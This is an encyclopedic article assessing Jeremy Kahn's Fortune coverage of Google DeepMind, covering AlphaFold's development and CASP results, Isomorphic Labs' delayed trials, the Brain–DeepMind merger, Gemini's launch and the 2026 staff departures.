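# Jeremy Kahn's Fortune reporting on Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and AI for science

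## Jeremy Kahn, DeepMind and the articles in question

Jeremy Kahn is the AI editor of Fortune, the US business magazine, where he has written about the London AI laboratory DeepMind since 2019. His articles cover the lab's scientific work, above all AlphaFold, a series of AI systems that predict the three-dimensional shape of proteins. They also cover the lab's place inside Google and co-founder Demis Hassabis's views on the future of AI. Kahn's evidence ranges from interviews inside the lab to safety reports that anyone can download, and the reliability of each article depends largely on the evidence he had.

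### Kahn's career

Kahn began at Fortune in New York, where he worked from 1997 to 2004. He was then managing editor of The New Republic until 2006, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, and reported from New Delhi from 2007 to 2011. He then spent eight years at Bloomberg, until 2019. His biography on Fortune's website, *Jeremy Kahn*, lists his Bloomberg jobs as technology reporter and senior writer for Bloomberg Markets magazine. His SXSW London festival biography, also titled *Jeremy Kahn*, adds that he covered AI. Neither biography mentions a Bloomberg article on DeepMind.

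Kahn was writing about DeepMind within months of his return to Fortune. In *DeepMind's Latest A.I. Predicts Kidney Injuries 48 Hours in Advance* (Kahn, 2019), published on 31 July 2019, he described software meant to warn hospitals which patients would develop a dangerous kidney condition. That October he reported on a DeepMind system that could compete with the world's top StarCraft II players. Fortune later made him AI editor, responsible for building a small team and expanding the newsletter Eye on AI to two issues a week. He is the newsletter's lead author. Simon & Schuster published his book, *Mastering AI: A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future*, in July 2024.

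His degrees are in history and international relations. Like most of his readers, he therefore depends on what scientists tell him about protein chemistry, so it matters which scientists he asks.

### DeepMind and Hassabis

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do many different tasks as well as people or better. Hassabis described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else".

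*Know when to fold 'em* (Kahn, 2020), a long feature from November, gives Kahn's fullest account of Hassabis's background. Hassabis was a chess master by 13 and at one time ranked second in the world for his age. He worked for a video games company while still at school, studied computer science at Cambridge, and in 1998 started a games studio that won awards and later closed. He then earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. Both games and neuroscience influenced DeepMind, which trained its early systems on games and built them from software loosely modelled on the brain.

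Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, then worth more than $600 million. Meta had offered more, and Hassabis explained in a video interview with Fortune why he chose Google anyway. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a long account of the companies' relationship, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind Google's money and computing power while letting it run as a separate entity.

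Ten people familiar with Hassabis's time at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders tried to shield DeepMind from corporate interference, and that for several years he tried to spin it off or at least loosen its ties to Google. DeepMind was in a weak position to insist because it had few products of its own, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered its 2018 loss of £470 million. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's AI research lab in California, to form Google DeepMind.

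Hassabis ran the merged lab as chief executive until he gave up the job in August 2026. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, as he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-design company that came out of DeepMind in 2021.

### How the systems learn

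Kahn's articles assume, or explain in passing, a few terms from machine learning.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that a photograph shows a cat. At first the weights are arbitrary and the answers are useless. Training means measuring how wrong each answer is and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, often millions of times. "Deep" learning means that the network has many layers.

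In supervised learning, engineers train a network on examples whose correct answers are known. They give the network an input, compare its output with the known answer and adjust the weights. For AlphaFold, the examples were about 170,000 proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured and placed in a public database. The method requires such examples, and the trained network may do badly on cases unlike them.

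Reinforcement learning trains a program without giving it the correct answers. The program acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Games suit this method better than most other problems do. As Kahn explained in the 2020 feature, a program can play endlessly without harming anyone, and points and wins clearly define success.

DeepMind made its name by combining reinforcement learning with deep networks. Its first well-known program learned to play old Atari games such as Pong and Breakout at superhuman level, which helped attract Google. AlphaGo, trained largely by playing against itself, then beat Lee Sedol, a leading Go champion, in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaZero extended the approach to almost any two-player, turn-based game in which neither side has hidden information. StarCraft II was harder because it runs in real time. Kahn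 (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2* that researchers regarded DeepMind's StarCraft II result as a milestone.

Hassabis told Kahn that games were "just a training ground", but they were an imperfect one for biology. His team first hoped to solve protein folding the way it had solved Go. Protein folding has no opponent, however, so the program could not improve by playing against itself, and the team turned to supervised learning.

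### Reporting from inside the lab

Kahn's DeepMind articles fall into three broad groups: features and news that depend on access to the lab, newsletter analysis that mixes reporting with opinion, and reports on public statements and company documents. Some articles fit more than one group.

The feature published on 30 November 2020 is the clearest example of Kahn's access to DeepMind. He quoted four people there: Hassabis, the protein team's leader John Jumper, the head of the science division Pushmeet Kohli, and Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who built the team's test sets. The article came out on the same day as the results of CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The feature is too long to have been written that day, so DeepMind had evidently given Kahn access beforehand.

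This kind of access provides details that no outsider could supply. Tunyasuvunakool told Kahn that the first excellent results, in November 2019, made her feel sick, because she assumed she had accidentally included proteins from the training data in the test. She and her colleagues spent days looking for the mistake and found none. The episode shows how the team worked and what it worried about, but the only witnesses were DeepMind employees, who were discussing a success with the company's approval.

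The scientific claim is better supported, because Kahn did not have to rely on DeepMind's word. The organisers of CASP held the measured structures and scored the predictions against them. John Moult, the biologist who directs the contest, suspected an error and arranged a further test on a structure nobody had yet worked out. Kahn also quoted two outside scientists, the Nobel Prize-winning structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan and the protein structure expert Janet Thornton.

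Their testimony covers the accuracy of the predictions, but not the feature's suggestion that the system could cut years and hundreds of millions of dollars from the development of a drug. In 2020 that was a forecast, even though eminent people shared it. Kahn's kidney article shows how quickly such prospects can change. He wrote in July 2019 that the research brought DeepMind's health unit closer to having a product to sell. Google absorbed the unit into its own health division that same year.

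### Newsletter analysis

In Eye on AI, Kahn writes in the first person and argues a case. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026), the issue of 23 June 2026, is typical. It followed news that Jumper was leaving for Anthropic and that Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher on Google's Gemini models, was leaving for OpenAI. Both companies are Google's rivals.

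The departures the article reports are public facts. Its description of Google DeepMind's culture as bureaucratic comes from current and former employees whom Kahn did not name, count or quote individually. The suggestion that some senior people at Google may see no need to be bold is his own conjecture, as his wording makes reasonably clear.

Kahn's account of Jumper's motives is harder to classify. Neither man had said publicly why he was leaving, and Kahn thought money was an unlikely explanation. He had interviewed Jumper "numerous times" over four years, for Fortune and for his book, and did not think he was mainly interested in money. Kahn concluded that Jumper probably saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which he called much worse news for Google DeepMind.

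This is informed opinion, and Kahn disclosed its basis, but it is still a journalist's judgement of the character of a man he had mostly met in interviews. Engineers later gave his colleague Beatrice Nolan a more mixed explanation of the departures for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). They mentioned frustration at falling behind, but also aggressive poaching and the hope of getting rich on shares in labs about to go public. They were talking about the departures in general, so Kahn may still be right about Jumper.

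Analysis is useful as a dated record of what a well-placed observer thought, but some of it is too hedged for any later event to prove wrong. In a September newsletter, for example, Kahn (2021) wrote that AGI might be years or decades away, or might never arrive, but that it suddenly seemed closer.

### Public statements and company documents

On 17 April 2025 Kahn and Nolan reported in Fortune that Google had published a safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks after releasing the model. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome". Such a report, often called a model card, is supposed to tell outsiders what a model can do, where it fails and how its developer tested it.

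A reporter can write an article like this without the company's cooperation. The two release dates are public, and a reader who doubts the expert can open the report and judge how much is in it. The weakness is that nobody can tell from the report alone whether a lack of detail means Google did little testing or tested thoroughly and did not publish the results.

Speeches and interviews raise a similar difficulty. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body to oversee AI, modeled on the one that supervises US brokerages. Kahn could establish what Hassabis had proposed and ask whether it was a good idea, which was the question in the headline of his 21 July 2026 article. But a transcript cannot show whether Hassabis's private views match his public ones.

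### The limits of access

Critics of access journalism usually worry that reporters will flatter people they need to interview again. Kahn has needed many interviews, and he drew on interviews with Jumper for a book as well as for articles. He also co-chairs Fortune's AI conferences, which give the magazine its own reasons to stay on good terms with the leading labs.

His articles give the charge only modest support. The 2020 feature is admiring, but it also reports DeepMind's losses and the finding that a hospital partner had broken British data protection law by giving the company millions of patients' records. The June 2026 newsletter is unflattering to Google. It opens with many talented people leaving the lab and goes on to describe a culture "sometimes bordering on sclerotic".

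Selection is the more serious problem, because a company that grants access chooses what reporters see and when. In 2020 DeepMind made its people available to discuss a success, and they spoke frankly about the setbacks along the way. If the project had failed, Kahn probably wouldn't have gotten those interviews, and readers might never have heard of the effort.

For Nolan's article of 10 August 2026, three current employees and one former one, speaking without the company's permission, told her about missed deadlines, 60-hour weeks and a chief executive they seldom saw. Google disputed parts of this and said that Hassabis was often in the London office. Readers cannot tell who the sources were or what grievances they had, and four people are a small sample of a lab that already employed more than 1,000 in 2020. Official access and anonymous sources each miss different things, but on how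 well Google DeepMind was running, Nolan's four sources are better evidence than approved interviews.

### Whose article is it?

Kahn is Fortune's best-known writer on AI, but other people wrote much of its DeepMind coverage. Tristan Bove and Emma Burleigh wrote widely read stories about Hassabis's forecasts of AGI, and Allie Garfinkle has written on Isomorphic Labs. Nolan reported the change of leadership on the day it happened, in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), and published her account from inside the lab five days later. Between May and August 2026, Fortune's *Google DeepMind* topic page also listed stories by Andrew Nusca, Orianna Rosa Royle and Indrani Sen.

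Kahn shares the byline with David Meyer on the Nobel Prize story of 9 October 2024 (Meyer and Kahn, 2024) and with Nolan on the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. Even Eye on AI is not always his work alone, since he wrote the issue of 17 September 2019 with Jonathan Vanian.

Attributing other reporters' articles to Kahn gives readers a wrong impression of his judgement. Burleigh's story of 6 June 2025 had a headline in which Hassabis predicts that AI will rival humans within five years and that people will "colonize the galaxy" in 2030. A reader who took it for Kahn's would think him more excitable about AGI than his own newsletters suggest. Crediting him with Nolan's article of August 2026 would make it seem that he, rather than Nolan, had found the dissenting engineers.

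## Reporting on AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize and Isomorphic Labs

Kahn wrote Fortune's main articles on AlphaFold, from its success at CASP in November 2020 to its fifth anniversary in 2025. He also reported the launch of Isomorphic Labs, but his colleagues and other publications have done most of the later reporting on the company.

### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Once a cell has made the chain, the chain folds within milliseconds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs work by attaching to a particular site on a protein, so drug designers want to know the protein's shape in detail.

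Measuring a protein's shape is slow. In X-ray crystallography, researchers turn a solution of the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out the protein's shape from the pattern the rays make. In his 2020 feature, Kahn cited a University of Toronto estimate of about 12 months and $120,000 per protein. Biologists then knew of more than 200 million proteins and had measured the shapes of fewer than 200,000.

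The alternative was to calculate the shape. The chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that a protein's sequence alone should determine its structure, so a good enough program could predict the structure from the sequence. The program could not simply try shapes at random, because Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, had worked out in the 1960s that such a search would take longer than the age of the universe.

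Kahn usually writes that AlphaFold works from a protein's DNA sequence, but its input is the amino acid sequence, as Jumper and colleagues explained in their 2021 Nature paper. DNA encodes the amino acid sequence, so the shorthand does little harm.

### From Go to AlphaFold 2

The lack of an opponent was one of several reasons AlphaGo's method did not carry over to proteins. Kahn also reported that a protein has even more possible configurations than Go has moves. Feedback is much harder to get as well, because only a laboratory measurement can show whether a predicted shape is right, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner at once.

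For its supervised approach, DeepMind borrowed an idea biologists were already using. Related proteins in different species have similar sequences, and comparing them reveals pairs of amino acids that tend to change together. These pairs often touch in the folded protein, even when they are far apart along the chain. When two amino acids touch, a change in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too.

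Earlier programs had used this evidence to predict whether two amino acids touch. For the first AlphaFold, DeepMind trained a network to predict the distance between every pair, which carries more information than a yes or a no. Jinbo Xu, a scientist in Chicago, had independently proposed a similar method, and Kahn credited him. A second network predicted angles between amino acids. A conventional program then refined the rough shape that the distances and angles implied.

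After the 2018 contest, the team started again. Jumper told Kahn that for three months nothing they tried beat the old system, and they began to panic. They eventually produced AlphaFold 2, which replaced the separate parts with a single network that produces a three-dimensional structure directly. Its central mechanism, called attention, calculates how much weight each piece of the input should have in interpreting the others. An amino acid at one end of the chain can therefore strongly affect where the network places one at the other end. Jumper compared the process to a jigsaw puzzle, in which people first join the pieces they are sure of and then work out how those groups fit together.

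### How CASP scored the predictions

CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The scorers lay the predicted structure over the measured one and count how many amino acids fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their measured positions. An angstrom is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of a typical atom. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

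Suppose a protein has ten amino acids, and a prediction puts five of them within 1 angstrom, seven within 2, eight within 4 and nine within 8. The GDT score is (50 + 70 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 72.5. The tenth amino acid could be off by 9 angstroms or by 90 without changing the score. GDT measures only one backbone atom in each amino acid, so a high score is weaker evidence about the side chains, the parts that stick out from the backbone and often come into contact with a drug.

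In 2018 AlphaFold had the best score on 25 of the 43 hardest proteins, and the next team had the best score on three. It still could not replace laboratory work. The table combines figures from the feature with those in Kahn's news story of the same day, *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins* (Kahn, 2020).

| | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
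| GDT on the hardest proteins | 58 (average) | 87 (median) |
| Lead over the next best team on those proteins | about 6 points | about 26 points |
| Predictions as good as crystallography | about 3 of 104 | more than two-thirds of over 100 |

The median score across all proteins in 2020 was 92. The 29-point rise on the hardest proteins is approximate because Kahn compared an average for 2018 with a median for 2020. AlphaFold's much larger lead over other teams leaves little doubt that it improved.

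### Checking for a mistake

Predictions for about 50 newly published structures, many accurate to within 1.5 angstroms, alarmed Tunyasuvunakool in November 2019. Her team searched for leaked training data and found none, but this was an internal check by DeepMind.

Moult wondered in 2020 whether DeepMind had obtained unpublished data. As a further test, he turned to Andrei Lupas, a protein scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology in Tübingen. Lupas had X-ray data for a protein but had never worked out one key piece of its structure. He went back to the data with AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide, and "the correct structure just fell out within half an hour", he told Kahn. The structure could not have been leaked because nobody had solved it, and Lupas could use the X-ray data to test the prediction independently. This was only one protein, but together with the contest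 results it makes a leak a very unlikely explanation.

*DeepMind's new protein-folding A.I. is already helping* (Kahn, 2020) describes another check on AlphaFold, made during the pandemic. In March 2020 DeepMind published predicted structures for six little-studied coronavirus proteins. Academic groups had also used algorithms to predict some of these structures, and got very different shapes. Jumper's team had planned to leave AlphaFold 2's confidence score until the end of the project, but built it in a hurry to find out which parts of the predictions to trust. Three months after DeepMind published its predictions, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, measured one of the six proteins with an electron microscope, and the prediction proved accurate.

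### What "solved" meant

CASP's organisers declared the 50-year-old protein-folding problem solved, and Kahn reported this without objection. The claim holds for a narrow version of the problem, predicting a single protein's final shape from its sequence. Kahn made part of this limit clear by writing in the news story that DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 only on single proteins, and by ending the feature with the protein interactions that biologists still wanted to predict.

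Kahn was less clear that AlphaFold 2 doesn't show how a protein folds. It predicts the final shape but not the path the chain takes to reach it, so it doesn't explain how real proteins fold so quickly. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers mainly to simulate how proteins move and fold, which AlphaFold 2 cannot do, but the feature presents the project as a laborious search for the right structure.

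Kahn also suggested that crystallography and electron microscopy might become obsolete, but researchers have often used AlphaFold alongside them. For example, two scientists at the University of Missouri combined electron microscopy with AlphaFold's predictions to find the structure of apoB100, a large protein at the core of "bad" cholesterol.

### The paper and the database

In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's method and code. In *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge*, Kahn (2021) explained the network's two stages. The first, with 48 blocks of layers, compares the protein with related sequences and gradually refines a prediction of its backbone. The second, with eight more blocks, turns this into a detailed structure. He also reported the limits that DeepMind acknowledged, including that accuracy fell sharply when fewer than about 30 related sequences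 were available.

The article contains some minor technical errors. Kahn described the curling ribbons in pictures of proteins as side chains, but they represent the backbone. He also wrote that outside scientists would have to train the network themselves to use it. A week later, in *In giant leap for biology, DeepMind's A.I. reveals secret building blocks* (Kahn, 2021), he wrote that anyone with basic programming skills could download and run a version, which agrees with his later articles.

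That second story was about a free database of 350,000 predicted structures, covering almost every human protein. Kahn reported that AlphaFold had very high confidence in 36% of its human protein predictions and at least some confidence in 58%. He also reported that laboratories had previously determined structures for only 17% of human proteins. DeepMind's Nature paper on the database gives all three figures as shares of amino acids, not of whole proteins. The difference matters because AlphaFold can predict one part of a protein confidently and provide almost no useful information about another.

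Scientists estimate that about 40% of human proteins are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape on their own. Jumper pointed out that this was close to the 42% in which AlphaFold had little confidence. He thought a low confidence score might turn out to be a good sign of disorder, but said this needed more research.

Kahn estimated that DeepMind might need about two years to reach its goal of 130 million structures. In *A.I. is rapidly transforming biological research*, Kahn (2022) reported that it had published about 200 million within one year. By then, other scientists had combined AlphaFold with electron microscopy to model the nuclear pore complex, which consists of about 1,000 proteins and controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Jumper had not expected anyone to do this so soon.

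### AlphaFold 3

*Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (Kahn, 2024) describes AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and the small molecules used as drugs. It relies less than its predecessor on comparisons between related proteins. It generates structures by diffusion, a technique from image generators. The program starts with atoms in random positions and adjusts them step by step until they form a plausible structure.

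Kahn reported 76% accuracy for proteins binding to small molecules, compared with 52% for the best earlier software, and 65% compared with 28% for proteins binding to DNA. He also reported 62% accuracy for interactions between proteins, which he described as more than double AlphaFold 2's performance. In the Nature paper, the 62% figure applies to antibodies binding to their targets, an especially difficult case. The improvement for protein pairs in general was much smaller.

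Kahn wrote that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic had run these tests themselves. He quoted nobody from outside the two companies on the system's accuracy, so this article offers less independent evidence than his 2020 feature did. He also relied on the companies' own account for their conclusion that the benefits far outweighed any added risk of bioweapons, although Jumper said they had consulted more than 50 experts.

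### Is science AI's best use?

Kahn made his broadest claim for this work in the title of a November 2025 article, *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app* (Kahn, 2025). He reported that more than 3.3 million people had used AlphaFold 2 and that more than 40,000 academic papers had cited the original work. Google DeepMind also counted more than 400 successful patent applications that mentioned AlphaFold. Researchers had used it to help find a previously unknown group of proteins that sperm need to fertilise an egg.

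These figures are good evidence that AlphaFold has become a standard tool in biology, but weaker evidence that science is AI's best use, because Kahn did not compare the benefits of AI in science with those of its other uses. The article's strongest statement of that idea comes from Kohli, who runs Google DeepMind's science work and has an obvious interest in it. Protein folding was also unusually well suited to AI, with plenty of measured examples and a respected contest to test the results.

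Kahn has also covered Google DeepMind's work on weather, nuclear fusion and geometry. Kohli told him in 2021 that the team was already applying lessons from AlphaFold to fusion. Success is easier to judge in weather and geometry than in fusion. Forecasters can soon compare a forecast with the actual weather, and a mathematician or a computer can check a geometry proof line by line, but a method for controlling fusion needs tests on an expensive machine. In December 2025, Kahn also covered the company's partnership with the UK government, which is an agreement to do research rather than a scientific result.

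### The Nobel Prize

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry on 9 October. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of it for protein structure prediction, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) correctly notes. David Baker of the University of Washington won the other half for designing new proteins by computer. Kahn's 2025 anniversary article mentioned only Hassabis and Jumper, which could leave readers thinking they had won the whole prize.

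Baker's laboratory helped create Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins for points, and Kahn had traced Hassabis's interest in protein folding to that game. Kahn's coverage of the prize includes the joint story with Meyer on the day of the announcement. Sage Lazzaro wrote Fortune's newsletter the following day.

The academy's decision confirms that leading scientists regard structure prediction as a major achievement. It does not show that AlphaFold has produced better medicines, and the academy did not give the prize for that.

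### Isomorphic Labs and its first human trials

When DeepMind opened its database in July 2021, Kahn wrote that the company was leaving "incalculable economic value on the table". Less than four months later, Alphabet launched Isomorphic to make money from AI drug design. In *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*, Kahn (2021) warned that academics might worry about their access to future systems. The concern was reasonable because, although the database stayed free and grew, AlphaFold 3 was available at launch only through a website for non-commercial use. By late 2025, academics could use it for free, but companies other than Google and Isomorphic could not use it at all.

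Kahn also noted in 2021 that several rival companies already had drugs in early human trials. Isomorphic has since raised far more money than most biotech companies, but it has not reached that stage. Its forecasts have slipped:

- In January 2025 Hassabis said he hoped to have "AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", according to Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* (2025).
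- In July 2025 Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, said the company was "getting very close" to testing drugs in people. Nolan (2025) reported this in *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*.
- In January 2026 Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026, as described in Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

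According to Quartz (2026), Hassabis later told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, which come before any tests in people. This is hard to reconcile with his original words, although he had presented the date only as a hope.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025, and *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reported further rounds of $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on 17 November. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (pharmaphorum, 2026) put the company's estimated value at $50 billion and reported that it still had no drug candidate in clinical trials. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive pre-clinical results in cancer and immunology but gave no date for a first trial. A cancer research partnership with the drug company MSD followed within a week (Robinson,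 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*). By early December there was still no news of a first human trial.

### Faster research and approved medicines

AlphaFold has sped up some early research. Ben Perry of the Drugs for Neglected Diseases Initiative, a non-profit, told Kahn in 2021 about a molecule that killed the parasite that causes leishmaniasis, a tropical disease. His team could not image the protein they thought the molecule attacked. AlphaFold supplied a structure, which effectively let them start a new drug project. Scientists have also used AlphaFold to identify two approved drugs that might treat Chagas disease, another tropical disease.

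To become an approved medicine, a molecule must bind tightly to its target, reach the right part of the body, avoid serious side effects and help patients. Isomorphic Labs' newer software estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which AlphaFold 3 does not do. The company announced in February 2026 that it had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on one difficult test of how drugs fit proteins. That test does not measure most of the other requirements for a medicine.

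*The pioneer behind Google Gemini is tackling an even bigger challenge* (Garfinkle, 2026) gave typical costs for each stage of drug development. The stages before human trials add up to roughly $22 million to $37 million per candidate, while the trials cost $1 billion to $2 billion. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail. At ten candidates per approved drug, the early work comes to about $220 million to $370 million. To save the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that Kahn suggested in 2020, AI would have to eliminate most of that early work or, more plausibly, choose drugs that fail less often in trials.

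Nobody can yet say whether Isomorphic's drugs will fail less often, because none has entered a trial. By 2025 Kahn had become more cautious, writing that AlphaFold's effect on drug discovery was "yet to be proven". Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at Novartis, an Isomorphic partner, told Garfinkle that AI might cut the average time from discovery through trials to five years. She expected most of the time saved to come from discovery and could not see the total falling much further, because researchers would still have to test drugs in people.

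## Analysis of the Google Brain merger, Gemini and staff departures

Google announced in April 2023 that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain. In his newsletter of 28 April, *The Google Brain-DeepMind merger is good for Google* (Kahn, 2023), Kahn argued that the merger made good business sense but might be bad for the public. Since then the merged lab has built the Gemini models, fallen behind its rivals, lost several of its best-known researchers and tried to catch up again.

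### Why Google had two labs

Google Brain already existed when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Kahn thought an immediate merger might have made sense. But Hassabis had negotiated independence for DeepMind, which ruled this out, and DeepMind kept its own leaders and its London headquarters. It sought more independence from Google, reportedly including a partial spin-off as a non-profit, but told staff in 2021 that it had given up.

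Kahn also saw a scientific reason for keeping the labs apart. Brain worked mostly on images and language, using supervised learning or unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, which Brain did relatively little of.

Brain and DeepMind were also managed differently. Brain resembled older corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs, where researchers largely chose their own projects. At DeepMind, Hassabis assigned teams to grand challenges, moved staff towards the most promising approaches and closed projects that missed their milestones. He told Kahn that he had partly copied Robert Oppenheimer's management of the Manhattan Project.

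The two labs competed for staff and for time in Google's data centres. At the 2018 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Kahn watched two DeepMind researchers ask a pair from Brain why they had not tried an obvious extension of their method. One of the Brain researchers replied that they would have, "If you guys hadn't been hogging all of our goddamn compute!" Kahn heard this himself, so it is better evidence of bad feeling than a second-hand story, but it does not show how much the competition held either lab back.

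### Why Google merged them

By 2023 Google Brain and DeepMind were doing much the same work. DeepMind had moved into images and language, and each lab had built its own large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Brain had PaLM and DeepMind had Gopher. They had also built separate chatbots, Brain's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. These systems need so much computing power that Kahn saw little sense in paying for two sets of them.

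Kahn attributed the urgency to a race with Microsoft to add generative AI to products. Google's dominance of internet search, its main source of profit, was at risk. The 2023 newsletter does not mention ChatGPT, which Microsoft's partner OpenAI had launched in November 2022. In June 2026 Kahn wrote more directly that ChatGPT's launch had created an emergency at Google. The two explanations are compatible, but the duplicated work gave Google a reason to merge the labs even without ChatGPT.

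Kahn also reported a less flattering theory from Margaret Mitchell, a former co-head of Brain's AI ethics team, who suggested that Google wanted the merger partly to hide how many researchers Brain was losing. Kahn noted that Google had fired Mitchell, so she was not a neutral observer, but Brain had lost a number of prominent researchers since 2021.

### Kahn's two warnings

Kahn's first warning was that the merged lab might do less of the science that had no direct bearing on Google's business. Since 2018, DeepMind had devoted much of its work to scientific tools, including AlphaFold and systems for controlling nuclear fusion reactions and deciphering damaged Greek inscriptions. Kahn called these tools essentially gifts to the world. If the lab did less of this work, he wrote, Alphabet would have rescued its profits but "we will all be poorer for it".

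Kahn also warned that the company's strong commercial reasons to hurry might override caution about AI's risks. Hassabis had advised against moving fast and breaking things, and Kahn hoped he would use his new position to insist on safety, but doubted that this would be enough.

### The first Gemini models

Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023. *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model* (Albergotti, 2023) reported Google's claim that Gemini beat every other model on 30 of 32 standard tests.

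Kahn does not seem to have covered the Gemini launch. Fortune lists no articles by him between 19 November 2023 and 2 January 2024. The magazine ran an Associated Press report instead, *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public* (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023). Sage Lazzaro, who wrote nearly every issue of Eye on AI that autumn, discussed Gemini in *Multimodal AI puts on quite a show* (Lazzaro, 2023).

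Kahn took up the subject in February 2024 in *Alphabet's Gemini AI rollout reveals the battle lines* (Kahn, 2024), which opens with a remark by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, that the winning product is the one everyone uses, which isn't always the best. This idea became an important part of Kahn's view of Google.

*Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI* (Kahn, 2024), published a week later, covered Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new model performed about as well as Google's largest one but cost less to run. It used a "mixture of experts" design, which combines many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each piece of input. Its main advance was its context window, or maximum prompt length, of up to one million tokens. Kahn put that at about 700,000 words, or an hour of video. The nearest publicly available rival could take 200,000 tokens.

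The article has some slips. Kahn described a token as slightly longer than a word, although by his own figures it is about 0.7 of a word. He also credited ChatGPT's new memory feature to a model called GPT-4.5, which he later attributed to Google. OpenAI did not release a model of that name until the following year.

His account of the demonstration is more careful. Oriol Vinyals, who helped develop the model, showed reporters how it could find a scene in a Buster Keaton film and explain its importance. When journalists asked about the examples, Vinyals implied that Google might have chosen them over less successful attempts. He said the model made things up as often as earlier Gemini models did, but gave no error rate. Kahn reminded readers that Google had edited a video for the December launch in a way that made Gemini look faster and more perceptive than it was. Vinyals's admissions were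 useful because Kahn had no outside test of the new model to report.

### The image controversy

Later that month Gemini drew widespread ridicule for historically inaccurate pictures of ancient Romans and Vikings. Google apologised, and in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan admitted that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive" and said the company had paused generating pictures of people. Kahn's statement that Google had disabled image creation was a little too broad.

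*What Google's 'woke' AI image controversy says about AI—and about Google* (Kahn, 2024) gives his explanation of the failure. Image generators trained on biased collections of pictures tend to produce biased pictures. Google seemed to have tried to correct this in two ways:

- It added hidden instructions to users' requests, telling Gemini to show an ethnically diverse set of people.
- It gave the model extra training on images that depicted diversity.

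Kahn thought the models of the time lacked the common sense to make an exception for a ninth-century Viking settlement when given a general instruction to show diverse people. He inferred Google's methods at least partly from Gemini's behaviour, and he worded his explanation to reflect that. He also blamed the engineers, who he thought should have expected people to ask for historical scenes.

Meredith Broussard, a journalism professor at New York University, told Kahn that the underlying mistake was trying to build a general-purpose system at all. Other critics wanted smaller models, each trained on carefully chosen data for a single purpose. Kahn thought it was unrealistic to expect companies to return to small models, because a single model for every use would make more money. He wanted researchers to make large models better at understanding what people mean. He was right about the commercial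 question, as Google and its main rivals have kept building general-purpose models.

The newsletter also shows how hard Google's position was. Pichai had promised that the company would be bold and responsible, and Kahn thought this obliged it to try harder than its competitors. Evidence of racial bias in images from OpenAI and Midjourney had barely affected investors' opinion of either company, but Alphabet's share price fell by more than 4% after Google tried to fix the problem.

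### The departures of Shazeer and Jumper

By late 2025 Google had recovered much of the ground it had lost to ChatGPT. Gemini 3 outperformed rival models, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency of its own, as Nolan recounted in August 2026. But by 23 June 2026, when Kahn wrote about Shazeer and Jumper, Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards.

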